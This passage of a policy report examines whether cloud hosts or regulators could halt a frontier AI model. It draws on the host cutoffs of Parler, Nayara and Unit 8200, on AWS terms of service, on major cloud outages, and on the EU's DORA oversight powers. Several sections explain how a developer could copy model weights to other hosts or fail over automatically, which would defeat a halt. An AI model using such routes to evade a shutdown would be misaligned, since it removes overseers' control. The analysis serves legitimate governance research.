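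By then, the unit had probably moved most of the archive. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to put the data on AWS. Amazon did not respond to a request for comment.

The unit may not have saved everything. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* described a filing in the US prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. According to the filing, the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security agency, gave the FBI six recordings of the man's calls and said Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the service that held them. Earlier reports had described extra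 backups. This is one small outlet's account of a filing, and it leaves open whether the originals still exist. If the account is accurate, Microsoft's restriction was still in force a year later, and the unit had left some data on the service despite having weeks of warning.

### What the standard terms allow

The current version of AWS's standard customer agreement, dated 1 June 2026, protects customers slightly better than the one Parler accepted. In 2021 AWS could terminate immediately for any reason that allowed it to suspend service. It must now usually wait 30 days after suspending, unless the customer cannot fix the problem. AWS can still suspend service "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that a customer's use poses a security risk to a third party, could expose AWS to liability, or could be fraudulent. It can also do so over a material breach or an unpaid bill.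 The waiting period would not have kept Parler online, because a suspension also takes a site down.

The termination clauses pose a greater risk to a developer. AWS can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can also do so immediately to comply with "the law or requests of governmental entities". A request doesn't have to be a legal order, so an official with no legal power to halt a model could ask AWS to drop its developer, and these terms would let AWS agree.

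Under the same agreement, AWS normally keeps a departing customer's data for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it after paying its bills. This does not apply when AWS terminates for cause or at a government's request, so in those cases a developer on standard terms would have no guaranteed time to retrieve its model weights. AWS also excludes liability for lost profits and downtime, and caps most other damages at a year's payments for the service concerned.

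Microsoft prohibits Azure customers from using its cloud and AI services "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations", a rule that could plausibly cover a model that helped its users attack other companies' systems. When Google Cloud suspends a project, "existing workloads are shut down", users lose access, and the project's owner gets an email, according to its guidance for customers. The guidance also describes ways for a customer to fix the violation and regain access.

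A customer with enough bargaining power can negotiate different terms. In 2021 Israel signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon. Leaked government documents indicate that it prohibits both companies from revoking or restricting Israel's access, even if they change their policies or find that Israel has violated their terms, according to Dawn's account of a Guardian investigation. Pearls and Irritations' *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’* contrasts this with Microsoft's freedom to act against Unit 8200. Google and Amazon denied legal wrongdoing in statements to Android Authority. If the unit did move its archive to AWS under that contract, Amazon had apparently promised not to cut it off.

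### What decided how much each customer lost

| | Parler | Nayara | Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Less than two days | None, by its own account | Press coverage seven weeks ahead; notice from Microsoft about a week ahead |
| Data | Little time to move it | Locked out until Microsoft relented | Apparently moved most of it |
| Next host | A Russian-owned service, then SkySilk | Microsoft again | AWS, reportedly |
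| What the host had to know | What users were posting in public | Who owned the company | What the unit kept in private storage |
| Time cut off | About five weeks | Days | More than a year, reportedly |

Unit 8200 seems to have lost the least, mainly because Microsoft's public investigation unintentionally gave it seven weeks to copy its data. The same problem could arise when a host tries to halt a dangerous model. Investigating carefully and hearing the developer's side will reduce mistakes, but it will also give the developer time to copy its weights to another cloud. AWS was able to give Parler far less time because the offending posts were public and Parler did not dispute them.

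Other hosts' willingness to take the customer mattered about as much. Lawfare concluded from the Unit 8200 case that private companies, not just governments, may use "kill switches". But Microsoft could cut off access only to its own machines. If Amazon accepted the archive, the surveillance could have continued much as before. Parler needed only ordinary web servers, which many companies rent out, but it took five weeks after the riot to get properly back online.

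Hosts also differ in how much they can learn about a customer's work. AWS could read Parler's posts like anyone else, and Microsoft needed only public information about Nayara's shareholders. With Unit 8200, Microsoft could measure the ministry's use of storage and AI services but would not look at the contents. Its May review found no violation, even though the archive was, by The Guardian's account, already in its data centre. It reached a different conclusion in September largely because journalists had told it where to look.

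A host would see a frontier model in each of these ways, depending on what the developer was doing. It knows who its very large customers are. It can test a public model by buying access like anyone else, and if it runs a copy for resale, it may also hold records of customers' traffic, as AWS does for Fable 5. Training and internal use are more like Unit 8200's archive, because the host can measure them but usually can't tell which model is involved.

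AWS's standard terms allow it to access customers' content only to run its services or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Suspicion alone would not entitle AWS to inspect a developer's files, although it might be enough for a suspension. Without the customer checks that some researchers have proposed, a host would probably learn about a hidden training run from one of the developer's employees or from a reporter. Microsoft's reforms since 2025 also depend largely on people. It is tightening its reviews before signing national security contracts and has given employees an anonymous way to report misuse.

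### How a frontier developer differs

There appears to be no public case of a hyperscaler cutting off a frontier developer on its own initiative. One might have threatened to do so in private contract talks, and outsiders would probably not have heard about it. Any prediction of how such a cutoff would go therefore has to rely on customers like Parler, which differ from a frontier developer in several ways.

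An AI developer's data is fairly easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and Unit 8200's archive was 4,000 times that size. Training data and saved versions from earlier in training add a lot more, but chips are the scarce resource. Parler needed little computing and still struggled to find a host. Plenty of hosts would want Anthropic's or OpenAI's business, but very few would have enough suitable chips idle.

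A frontier developer also has several hosts already. AWS took all of Parler offline in one night, but if it suspended Anthropic, Claude would keep running on other clouds, probably with slower service and tighter usage limits.

Contracts also differ, because companies that spend billions on computing do not have to accept the standard agreement. Anthropic, for example, has negotiated its own termination terms with its hosts. Nimbus is an example of how far such terms can go. A host that had given up its right to suspend service might have to choose between breaking a very large contract and continuing to run a model it thought was dangerous.

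A developer might do better in court than Parler did. Parler's contract claim failed because Parler did not deny breaching the contract. A developer would probably dispute that its model was dangerous, and the evidence would be technical and hard for a judge to assess within days. The developer could also point to hospitals, companies and government offices that relied on the model, which would make the public interest less one-sided. But Rothstein gave weight to AWS's argument that restoring the service would endanger the public, and a host could make the same argument about a model.

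Parler also claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter to reduce competition. It had no evidence of an agreement, and AWS was not yet hosting Twitter's main service. Anthropic could show that its hosts had a more obvious motive, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell competing models. But under the law Parler relied on, Anthropic would still have to prove that the host had made an agreement with another company, so the law would not apply to a host acting alone.

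If a host acted against a frontier developer, it would probably follow Microsoft's approach to Unit 8200 rather than AWS's to Parler. It could withdraw one model from resale, or take back the chips for one project, and leave the rest of the account running. The host would lose less revenue, and the developer would have less reason to sue. The developer would also keep its weights and most of its computing power.

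## Cloud outages and what they did to AI services

When a data centre fails, its customers lose their machines much as they would if the host deliberately cut them off. Outages are far more common than cutoffs, and each one shows how much an AI service depends on a single host. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which together hold nearly two-thirds of the cloud market, all had serious outages in 2025, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2025* (2025). In recent years, a cloud company's failure has usually disrupted some of a developer's services for a few hours. The widest stoppages came from faults in developers' own systems, namely OpenAI's software and a data centre that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs for its Grok models.

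### The AWS failure of October 2025

On 19–20 October 2025, an outage hit AWS's Northern Virginia region, one of its busiest. A region is a group of data centres that AWS runs as a unit. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, an unusually full account of the outage, divides the damage into three overlapping periods.

| Pacific time | What went wrong for customers | Length |
|---|---|---|
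| 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Programs could not connect to the DynamoDB database | 2 hours 52 minutes |
| 2:25 a.m. to 10:36 a.m. | New servers failed to launch; some later ones had network faults until 1:50 p.m. | 8 hours 11 minutes |
| 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Some load balancers, which spread traffic among servers, dropped connections | 8 hours 39 minutes |

The whole event lasted about 14.5 hours, until 2:20 p.m. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, gives a duration of more than 15 hours, apparently because it counts up to AWS's announcement that everything was working normally.

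DynamoDB is a database that AWS sells to customers and also uses to run many of its own services. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. The machines behind DynamoDB change constantly, so AWS updates the directory automatically. A program called the Planner regularly produces a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently enter the latest plan in the directory, so that updates continue if one copy breaks.

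That night, one Enactor became unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but it did not check again. While it kept retrying, the Planner produced many newer plans. A faster Enactor applied one of them and began deleting old plans. At that moment, the slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its own, much older one. The faster Enactor's clean-up then deleted that plan, even though it was now in use.

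Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process finishes first. It left DynamoDB's main address in the region empty, so programs looking for the database found no machines to connect to. It also left the records in a state no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to correct them by hand. AWS later switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. Gergely points out in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that AWS did not explain why one Enactor slowed down, or whether anything similar had happened before.

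### Why recovery took so long

AWS's engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the address by 2:25 a.m., less than three hours after the outage began. But the outage continued because the missing database had also damaged the control plane that launches customers' servers.

The control plane tracks AWS's physical machines through short-term leases. A management program checks each machine and renews its lease every few minutes, which requires the DynamoDB database. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired. Servers that were already running kept running, but the control plane could not start new ones on machines without a lease.

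When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew leases on machines across the region. There were so many machines that the attempts timed out, and the program queued more. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new requests and restarting parts of the program, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease again.

New servers could then start, but many could not communicate because a large backlog of the network settings they needed had built up overnight. Load balancers regularly test servers and stop sending traffic to any that fail. The system that runs these tests was bringing new servers into use before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment failed the tests, and the load balancers kept removing it and putting it back. Engineers turned off part of this automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. and gradually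 lifted the last limits on requests between 11:23 a.m. and 1:50 p.m.

Recovery took so long because most of these repairs had to happen in order. ThousandEyes judges that restoring traffic faster would probably have caused new failures. Some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, waited until 4:05 the next morning, more than a day after the first fault.

### Why spare machines did not help

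Customers who asked for new servers that night got "insufficient capacity" errors even though the region had not run out of computers. The errors occurred because the control plane excluded every machine without a lease, even if it was idle. A customer with a contract for extra machines could still have been unable to start one.

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer from earlier, had been serving its Petrel model from Northern Virginia. The copies of Petrel already running would have kept answering, but Tarn could not have replaced crashed servers or added more when American customers started work. If Tarn's login system used DynamoDB, customers might also have been unable to reach the copies that still worked.

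Keeping machines in a different region was more useful. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still read and write to those copies, though they fell out of sync with the originals in Virginia. But the regions were not fully separate. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every AWS region could not run queries with certain credentials, because a defect sent the credential checks to Virginia. Some customers also could not sign in to the AWS management console for other regions. For full protection, a developer would need machines already running with another cloud company, with the model loaded and enough chips to handle the extra traffic.

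ThousandEyes names Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services hit, but no frontier developer. The omission is weak evidence that the developers had little disruption, because the list is incomplete and brief errors at an AI service could easily have gone unnoticed among thousands of failing websites.

### What an outage costs

Most published figures for the cost of downtime come from industry surveys and reports, and they vary widely. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, in which 57% of operators put the cost of their most recent major outage above $100,000. It also cites New Relic's estimate that outages with a high impact on the business cost an average of $1.85 million an hour. A study of the world's 2,000 largest companies by Cisco's Splunk put the cost of downtime at about $15,000 a minute, or $900,000 an hour, according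 to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026).

At these hourly rates, the October 2025 outage would have cost a large company roughly $2.6 million (Splunk) to $5.3 million (New Relic) if it lost only DynamoDB, for just under three hours. If the company was down for the full 14.5 hours, the range would be roughly $13 million to $27 million.

Multiplying those sums by the number of AWS customers would give an implausibly large total. Most customers are much smaller than the companies Splunk studied, and many had only partial failures. Some sales were only postponed, since shoppers who couldn't order during the outage may have ordered later. Splunk and New Relic also sell software that monitors for outages, so they benefit when outages look expensive.

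Splunk estimates that the average large company loses $300 million a year to unplanned downtime. At $15,000 a minute, that would take about 333 hours, or two weeks. Few large companies stop completely for two weeks a year, so the total presumably combines many smaller failures in different systems. That rate is therefore probably a poor guide to the cost of losing one important supplier.

Customers would bear most of these losses, because AWS's standard terms exclude them. Customers would probably bear most of the losses from a halted model too, though a customer with a second model ready would lose much less. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reported that Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester recommended that businesses prepare this way after several AI services failed on the same morning in September 2026.

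### Outages that reached AI services

The outages below include failures at cloud companies and at developers' own facilities. The times cover customers' loss of service, which often outlasted the original fault.

| Date | Fault | AI services affected | What kept working | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | OpenAI's own software change | All OpenAI services | Nothing reliably | 4 hours 22 minutes |
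| 26 December 2024 | Power failure at an Azure data centre | ChatGPT, Sora and many developer services | OpenAI's text completions service | 4.5 hours; ChatGPT nearly 8 |
| 12 June 2025 | Google Cloud | ChatGPT and Claude, reportedly | Unclear | About 2.5 hours at Cloudflare |
| 10 June 2026 | Google's own database | Gemini | Unclear | About 7 hours; nearly 15 to full recovery |
| 3 September 2026 | SpaceXAI's Memphis data centre | Grok; possibly Claude | AWS, Azure and Google Cloud | Grok 3.5 hours; Claude about 3 |
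| 12 November 2026 | Microsoft 365's connection servers | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Azure is not on Microsoft's list of affected services | Nearly a day |

OpenAI had two outages about two weeks apart in December 2024. In the second, on 26 December, a cloud provider's data centre lost power at about 10:40 a.m. StatusGator, which tracks outages, identifies the site as Azure's South Central US region. UNB reported that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud partner, had disclosed a power problem that coincided with trouble at its Xbox cloud gaming service. More than 90% of requests failed for ChatGPT, the Sora video generator and several of OpenAI's developer services.

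But the text completions service, which lets other companies' programs send text to OpenAI's models and get text back, was unaffected, so at least some of the models were still running. The power failure had disabled databases and other supporting systems that ChatGPT and the other products needed.

OpenAI kept copies of its databases around the world, but it could not switch a whole region over to them without manual help from the cloud provider. The provider moved some databases, but the scale of OpenAI's systems slowed the work. Most services recovered by 3:11 p.m. and ChatGPT by 6:20 p.m. OpenAI said final recovery came only when the provider had restored the region. OpenAI promised to build a software layer that it controls between its products and the cloud databases, so that it could switch to the copies much faster.

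The outage on 11 December was wider than the one caused by the loss of a host's data centre later that month, although no data centre failed and the cause was a change OpenAI made itself. The company installed new monitoring software across its systems, which it runs as hundreds of clusters of machines, each with its own control plane. *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (Willison, 2024) quotes the company's explanation that the software made every machine send demanding requests to its cluster's control plane. In clusters with thousands of machines, these requests overwhelmed the control plane. OpenAI reported that all its products began to degrade at 3:16 p.m. and that the last did not fully recover until 7:38 p.m.

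The effect of Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 is harder to establish. The outage began at about 10 a.m. Pacific time, and VentureBeat listed ChatGPT and Claude among the AI services affected. The Google services that failed included storage and login. Some services also failed at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare blamed Google and recovered after two hours and 28 minutes.

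EMARKETER's *Google Cloud outage is latest case of pushing infrastructure* gives a longer list of unavailable services, taken from Downdetector, a website that counts user complaints. The list includes AWS and Azure, which makes it a doubtful record of what failed. AWS told Dataconomy in February 2026 that such trackers routinely show false spikes for companies that are working normally. AWS has an interest in making that argument, but it is plausible because users who can't open a website rarely know which of its suppliers has failed.

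People had trouble reaching ChatGPT and Claude that day, but the models themselves may have kept running. OpenAI had announced its partnership with Google Cloud only days earlier, so it probably did not yet rely much on Google's chips. ChatGPT's problems seem more likely to have come from a failure in logins or in Cloudflare's services.

### Three AI services on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all had problems within about an hour. Grok failed first or nearly first, at about 6:30 a.m. Pacific time, and was down for three and a half hours. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

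Anthropic could plausibly have been affected by the same fault as Grok, since it had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. It reported raised error rates for Claude at almost the same moment as Grok's failure, and later attributed them to an infrastructure problem without naming a host. OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour later and seems to have been separate. OpenAI found a routing error that started at 7:43 a.m. and fixed it at 8:17, though ChatGPT had more errors afterwards. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found that public information had not confirmed a common cause.

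Claude recovered in stages. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's updates, lists seven affected models, including several generations of Opus, Fable and Mythos. By 8:25 a.m. all but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had returned to normal error rates, and Anthropic said the problem was over as of 9:16. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, was not on the list but had a separate 22-minute disruption that day, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026).

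Anthropic restored most of the affected Claude models well over an hour before SpaceXAI restored Grok. The Memphis outage may have caused Claude's errors, and Anthropic may then have moved its traffic to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, none of which reported downtime. Claude and Grok may instead have had unrelated faults that happened to start together. If the first explanation is right, this is the best available example of a developer recovering from the loss of one host, though Claude had errors for about three hours. Anthropic could settle the question by saying which data centres were involved.

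A business that used Claude and kept Grok as a backup would have seen both fail at once, possibly because both depended on the same buildings. Dai told ITPro that customers cannot judge such risks when providers don't explain them. People online also speculated that Claude and Grok users had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but OpenAI blamed the routing error.

### Products that fail while the models keep running

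Microsoft's outage on 12 November 2026 was much larger than any of these. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it left 450 million users without email for nearly a day. The outage also disrupted Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software.

The fault was in the servers that connect users to Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a hidden Windows defect that made these servers freeze under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same servers, and North America was at its busiest, none of which would normally have caused trouble. As servers froze, Microsoft's systems automatically redistributed traffic, which presumably increased the load on the working servers. As with AWS's load balancers a year earlier, automation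 that protects customers from small faults may have worsened the outage.

Haranas includes OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected, but does not say how they were affected. Microsoft's list of affected services consists of office and business products, so the two companies probably lost access to email and documents rather than to the machines that run their models. However, Copilot users did lose access to their AI assistant.

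A database problem also disrupted Google's Gemini in June, as one had in OpenAI's case. Gemini became unavailable or unreliable on the web, on phones and in the Chrome browser because a database of information about software tools was overloaded, CRN reported. Google had designed the database's index in a way that concentrated traffic on a few parts of the database.

Some experts think the risk of such failures may be growing. Deutscher explains that frontier models have found thousands of security flaws, which gives engineers more fixes to install and less time to prepare each one. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the outages of that November week to companies patching flaws on a much larger scale than before. His explanation only partly fits Microsoft's outage, because one of the two bugs behind it had appeared the day before but the other had gone undetected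 for three months.

### Moving a model to another host

A developer that has copied its weights to another host still needs idle chips there, along with the databases, logins and billing that customers use to reach the model. OpenAI's outage on 26 December showed that those supporting systems can delay a move. The shortage of idle chips is likely to last longer than problems with those systems, because chips are expensive and developers use nearly all of theirs.

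Ordinary websites can often move between regions within minutes because web servers are largely interchangeable. ThousandEyes, in a report quoted by CRN, argued that running AI models "doesn't work that way" because the hardware is specialised and scarce. Claude's record supports this. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes a study of Downdetector complaints in which Claude's disruptions clustered around surges in demand and new model releases. If Anthropic sometimes struggles to meet demand with all its hosts working, it probably couldn't lose a large one without limiting customers' use.

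Moving work can still succeed on a smaller scale. On 26 and 27 March 2026, a network fault inside Anthropic's infrastructure caused errors in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic fixed the problem by moving the affected work to healthy infrastructure, but the incident lasted nine hours and 46 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026). The notice does not identify the infrastructure, so the work may have moved within one host. Moving to another host could take longer, particularly if its chips had a different design and Anthropic was not already running the model on them.

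The longest outage of 2026 began in March, when drones struck AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the war between Iran, the United States and Israel. The attacks damaged buildings, cut power and set off fire-suppression systems that flooded equipment, and AWS told customers to move their work elsewhere. IncidentHub reported in its review of the first half of the year that the Bahrain region was still unavailable and that AWS expected repairs to take several months. AWS had many other regions to offer these customers, but a developer that lost one of the few sites large enough to train a frontier model would have much less choice.

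### How a deliberate halt would differ

In nearly all these outages, the host and the developer both wanted the service back. In a deliberate halt, the host would leave the machines off, and a developer that agreed would not send the traffic elsewhere. The outages suggest that a host acting alone would rarely stop a model that already runs on several hosts. Most lasted less than a day, so they don't show whether a developer that opposed the halt could assemble enough replacement chips over the following weeks.

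Better preparation for outages also makes a halt by one host less effective. The software OpenAI promised after December 2024 would help it survive a power cut, but could also keep ChatGPT running after a host deliberately withdrew. If the software redirects traffic automatically, it might do so before anyone has told OpenAI that the shutdown was intentional. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) encourages similar preparation among banks by requiring them to plan for the loss of an important technology provider. A government that wanted both reliable AI services and the ability to stop them would have to send its order to the developer, or to every host at once.

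A broken control plane could also make it harder to halt a model. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's machines needed a new lease before the control plane could change or shut down the servers on them, but servers that were already running kept running. If AWS had wanted to stop a particular model in those hours, its usual method might have failed, and it might have had to disconnect the network or cut the power. Some customers could not sign in to the management console until 1:25 a.m., so a developer trying to shut down its own model could also have been locked out.

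The accidental outage most like a deliberate halt involved Railway, a company that hosts other firms' applications. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud's automated systems suspended Railway's account, and many of Railway's customers went offline, IncidentHub reported. Google's machines were presumably all working. A suspension can therefore be worse than a power failure for a customer that relies heavily on one host, because it can cut off all the customer's machines in every region at once.

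Restarting would probably be easier after a planned halt than after an accident, because much of AWS's delay came from expired leases and unintended backlogs. A developer that stopped accepting requests but left the model loaded could resume quickly. If it gave up the machines, it would have to obtain them again and reload the weights, and other customers might have taken the chips in the meantime. The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline is better evidence than an outage of how a deliberate stop and restart works, because Anthropic's hosts and machines kept working throughout.

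## The EU's oversight of critical technology providers

When a cloud outage disrupts one bank, the problem can spread to others, because banks owe one another money and share payment systems. Financial supervisors have therefore worried for years about dependence on cloud companies. They call the danger concentration risk, which arises when many firms, or one firm's essential functions, depend on a few providers that could fail or withdraw.

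The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms and their technology suppliers since January 2025. It lets EU supervisors directly oversee the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can demand documents and inspect buildings, but they can't order a provider to stop a service, and nearly every part of the law is designed to keep services running.

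### How dependence on a few suppliers became a systemic risk

The reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis mostly made banks financially stronger. In the preamble to DORA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), legislators acknowledged that technology had received less attention and that earlier rules often dealt with it by making firms hold extra capital. Extra capital can cover the losses from a failed computer system but can't restore the system.

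The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, examined financial firms' use of cloud services in December 2019. It saw no immediate threat to financial stability but thought the reliance of many firms on a few providers needed more attention. In July 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that this reliance could increase risks to stability unless regulators oversaw the providers directly. HM Treasury (2024) cites the committee's record in its approach to choosing which providers to oversee. The US Treasury raised similar concerns in February 2023 and added that smaller banks had little power to negotiate with cloud companies. The United States has no equivalent of DORA, although its bank regulators can examine some services that technology companies perform for banks.

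The EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets (the EBA, EIOPA and ESMA) jointly asked for a law on digital resilience in April 2019. A year later, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, warned that a local cyber incident could spread quickly from any of about 22,000 financial firms. The EU adopted such a law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in December 2022.

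The common argument is that sensible choices by individual banks can add up to a shared weakness. A bank that moves from its own ageing machines to AWS may well have fewer failures, but if most of its competitors do the same, they may all fail on the same day. No bank can see this risk building because it can't see the others' contracts. Nikhil Rathi, head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warned that where thousands of firms share providers, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system", according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

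Recent figures give the concern some support. Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026) reports that outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual review of incidents under DORA. At euro area banks, about one in five cyber incidents began with a supplier, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Most incidents therefore seem to start inside the firms. But these averages are a poor guide to the rare failure that hits hundreds of banks at once, which supervisors fear most.

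### What a bank has to do

Suppose a European bank wants to use Petrel, the model made by the fictional developer Tarn, to screen payments for fraud. The bank plans to buy Petrel from Cloud A, which runs its own copy and sells access to it.

The bank must first decide whether the screening is a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. Fraud screening probably is, so stricter rules apply. The bank then records the contract in its register of information, a list of all its contracts for technology services. It must report new contracts to its national supervisor at least once a year and hand over the full register on request.

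Before signing, the bank must also assess concentration risk. It has to check how quickly and at what cost it could move to another provider, and whether it would have several important contracts with Cloud A or with providers "closely connected" to Cloud A. The EU decided against strict caps on how much a firm may depend on one provider because it wanted to preserve freedom of contract. The bank can therefore sign even if it concludes that Cloud A is very hard to replace, provided it has weighed the alternatives and can manage the risk.

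These checks suit ordinary cloud services better than AI models. If the bank also bought Petrel from Cloud B as a backup, Cloud B's separate data centres would help if one of Cloud A's failed, but the bank would lose both copies if Tarn withdrew Petrel everywhere. If Cloud A also owned part of Tarn, the bank would have to judge whether the two companies were closely connected, and DORA's article on concentration does not specify how large a shareholding would count.

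For an important function, the bank also needs an exit plan that lets it leave the provider without disrupting its business, breaking financial rules or harming its customers. It has to test the plan and review it periodically. Leaving a cloud database mostly means moving data. Replacing Petrel would involve little data, but the new model would make different mistakes, so the bank would have to rewrite its instructions, run the new model on past payments and check that it caught as much fraud. If the bank started that work only after losing Petrel, it could be without reliable screening for weeks.

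DORA also requires the contract to let the bank recover its data when the contract ends and inspect the provider, either itself or through someone it appoints. The contract must also set a transition period in which the provider keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere. AWS's standard agreement, which allows immediate suspension and in some cases gives no guaranteed time to retrieve data, would probably not meet these requirements. A European bank therefore has a legal reason to insist on much better protection than Parler had.

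### How the EU chooses critical providers

A bank's own plans can't deal with a provider that thousands of firms share, so DORA also lets the three EU authorities designate critical third-party providers and oversee them directly. The authorities assess each provider on four criteria:

- how badly a large failure would affect financial services, given the number of firms that use the provider and the value of their assets
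- how many systemically important banks and other institutions rely on it
- how far firms rely on it for critical or important functions, either directly or through another supplier
- how hard it would be to replace, considering the number of real alternatives and the cost and risk of moving

The European Commission added numerical thresholds in 2024. The general threshold is 10%, applied to measures such as the share of firms in a category that use the provider for important functions. The authorities also use judgement. They assess a corporate group as a whole, so a company can't avoid designation by dividing its services among subsidiaries.

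The third criterion matters most for AI developers. A bank may buy software from a company that uses Claude in its product, and so depend on Anthropic without a contract with it. DORA counts such indirect dependence, but the authorities can measure it only if the registers record enough of the supply chain to include the AI developer.

For the first list, the authorities collected the registers, assessed the providers together with national supervisors, and notified those that met the criteria, which could respond before the final decision. The authorities published the names of the designated companies on 18 November 2025, according to EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Amazon, Google Named by EU Among ‘Critical’ Tech Providers for Finance Industry* (2025) reported that the list had 19 companies, including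 AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It also included the European arms of Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the list of designated providers. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but they qualified because banks already used their services heavily. Designating cloud providers still gives the authorities some oversight of certain frontier models. When a bank uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock, for example, AWS operates the service, so supervisors can examine how AWS manages it. In Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic operates Claude, they could examine Microsoft's arrangements with Anthropic but would have no direct authority over Anthropic.

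### What overseers can and cannot order

Each critical provider has a lead overseer. This is whichever of the three authorities supervises the firms with the largest share of assets among the provider's financial customers. A team that includes staff from national supervisors helps the lead overseer investigate, and the provider pays for the oversight through fees.

| Power | What officials can do | What happens if the provider refuses |
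|---|---|---|
| Information | Require contracts, policies, audit reports and incident reports | Daily penalties |
| Investigation and inspection | Examine records, question company representatives and enter premises | Daily penalties |
| Recommendations | Ask for changes to security, customer terms or subcontracting | The provider must explain itself within 60 days; the overseer can name it publicly |
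| Follow-up reports | Require an account of what the provider did about the recommendations | Daily penalties |
| Last resort | National supervisors require financial firms to suspend or end their use of a service | The order binds the financial firms, not the provider |

The penalty can reach 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses to comply, for up to six months, which adds up to about 0.5% of a year's turnover. A provider with annual sales of $100 billion could owe about $2.7 million a day and $500 million in total. That should be enough to make most companies hand over documents, but a company might accept the penalty if complying meant losing a major product.

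The penalty also doesn't apply when a provider refuses to follow a recommendation. A lead overseer could recommend that AWS change how it runs an AI service, and AWS could lawfully decline. The overseer could then publish the refusal, and national supervisors would tell banks to take the risk into account. The law relies on providers wanting to keep their financial customers, so it has less force over a company that could easily sell the same computing power to someone else.

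The lead overseer's closest equivalent to a shutdown power is its right to seal business premises and records during an inspection. Sealing a data centre could interrupt the services running there. But the seal can last only as long as the inspection needs, and the overseer must try to avoid disrupting customers outside finance. Sealing a working data centre to halt a model would therefore be very hard to justify.

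Inspectors have even less power outside the EU, where they cannot seal premises. They can inspect a site only if the provider consents and the local authorities do not object, so either the company or the US government could keep them out of a Microsoft data centre in Virginia. The overseer would then have to work from whatever documents it could get. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over the cloud companies, even though the list includes some of those companies' EU subsidiaries.

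DORA requires a provider from outside the EU to have a subsidiary in the Union within 12 months of being designated critical. Otherwise, financial firms cannot use its services. The subsidiary gives the EU a company it can question and fine, but the provider's servers can stay abroad because DORA doesn't require firms to keep data in Europe.

National supervisors can act more forcefully, but only against the financial firms they supervise. As a last resort, a supervisor can order a bank to suspend its use of a critical provider's service until the risks the lead overseer identified are addressed. It can also order the bank to end the contract. The provider must cooperate with the bank's departure but can keep serving its other customers.

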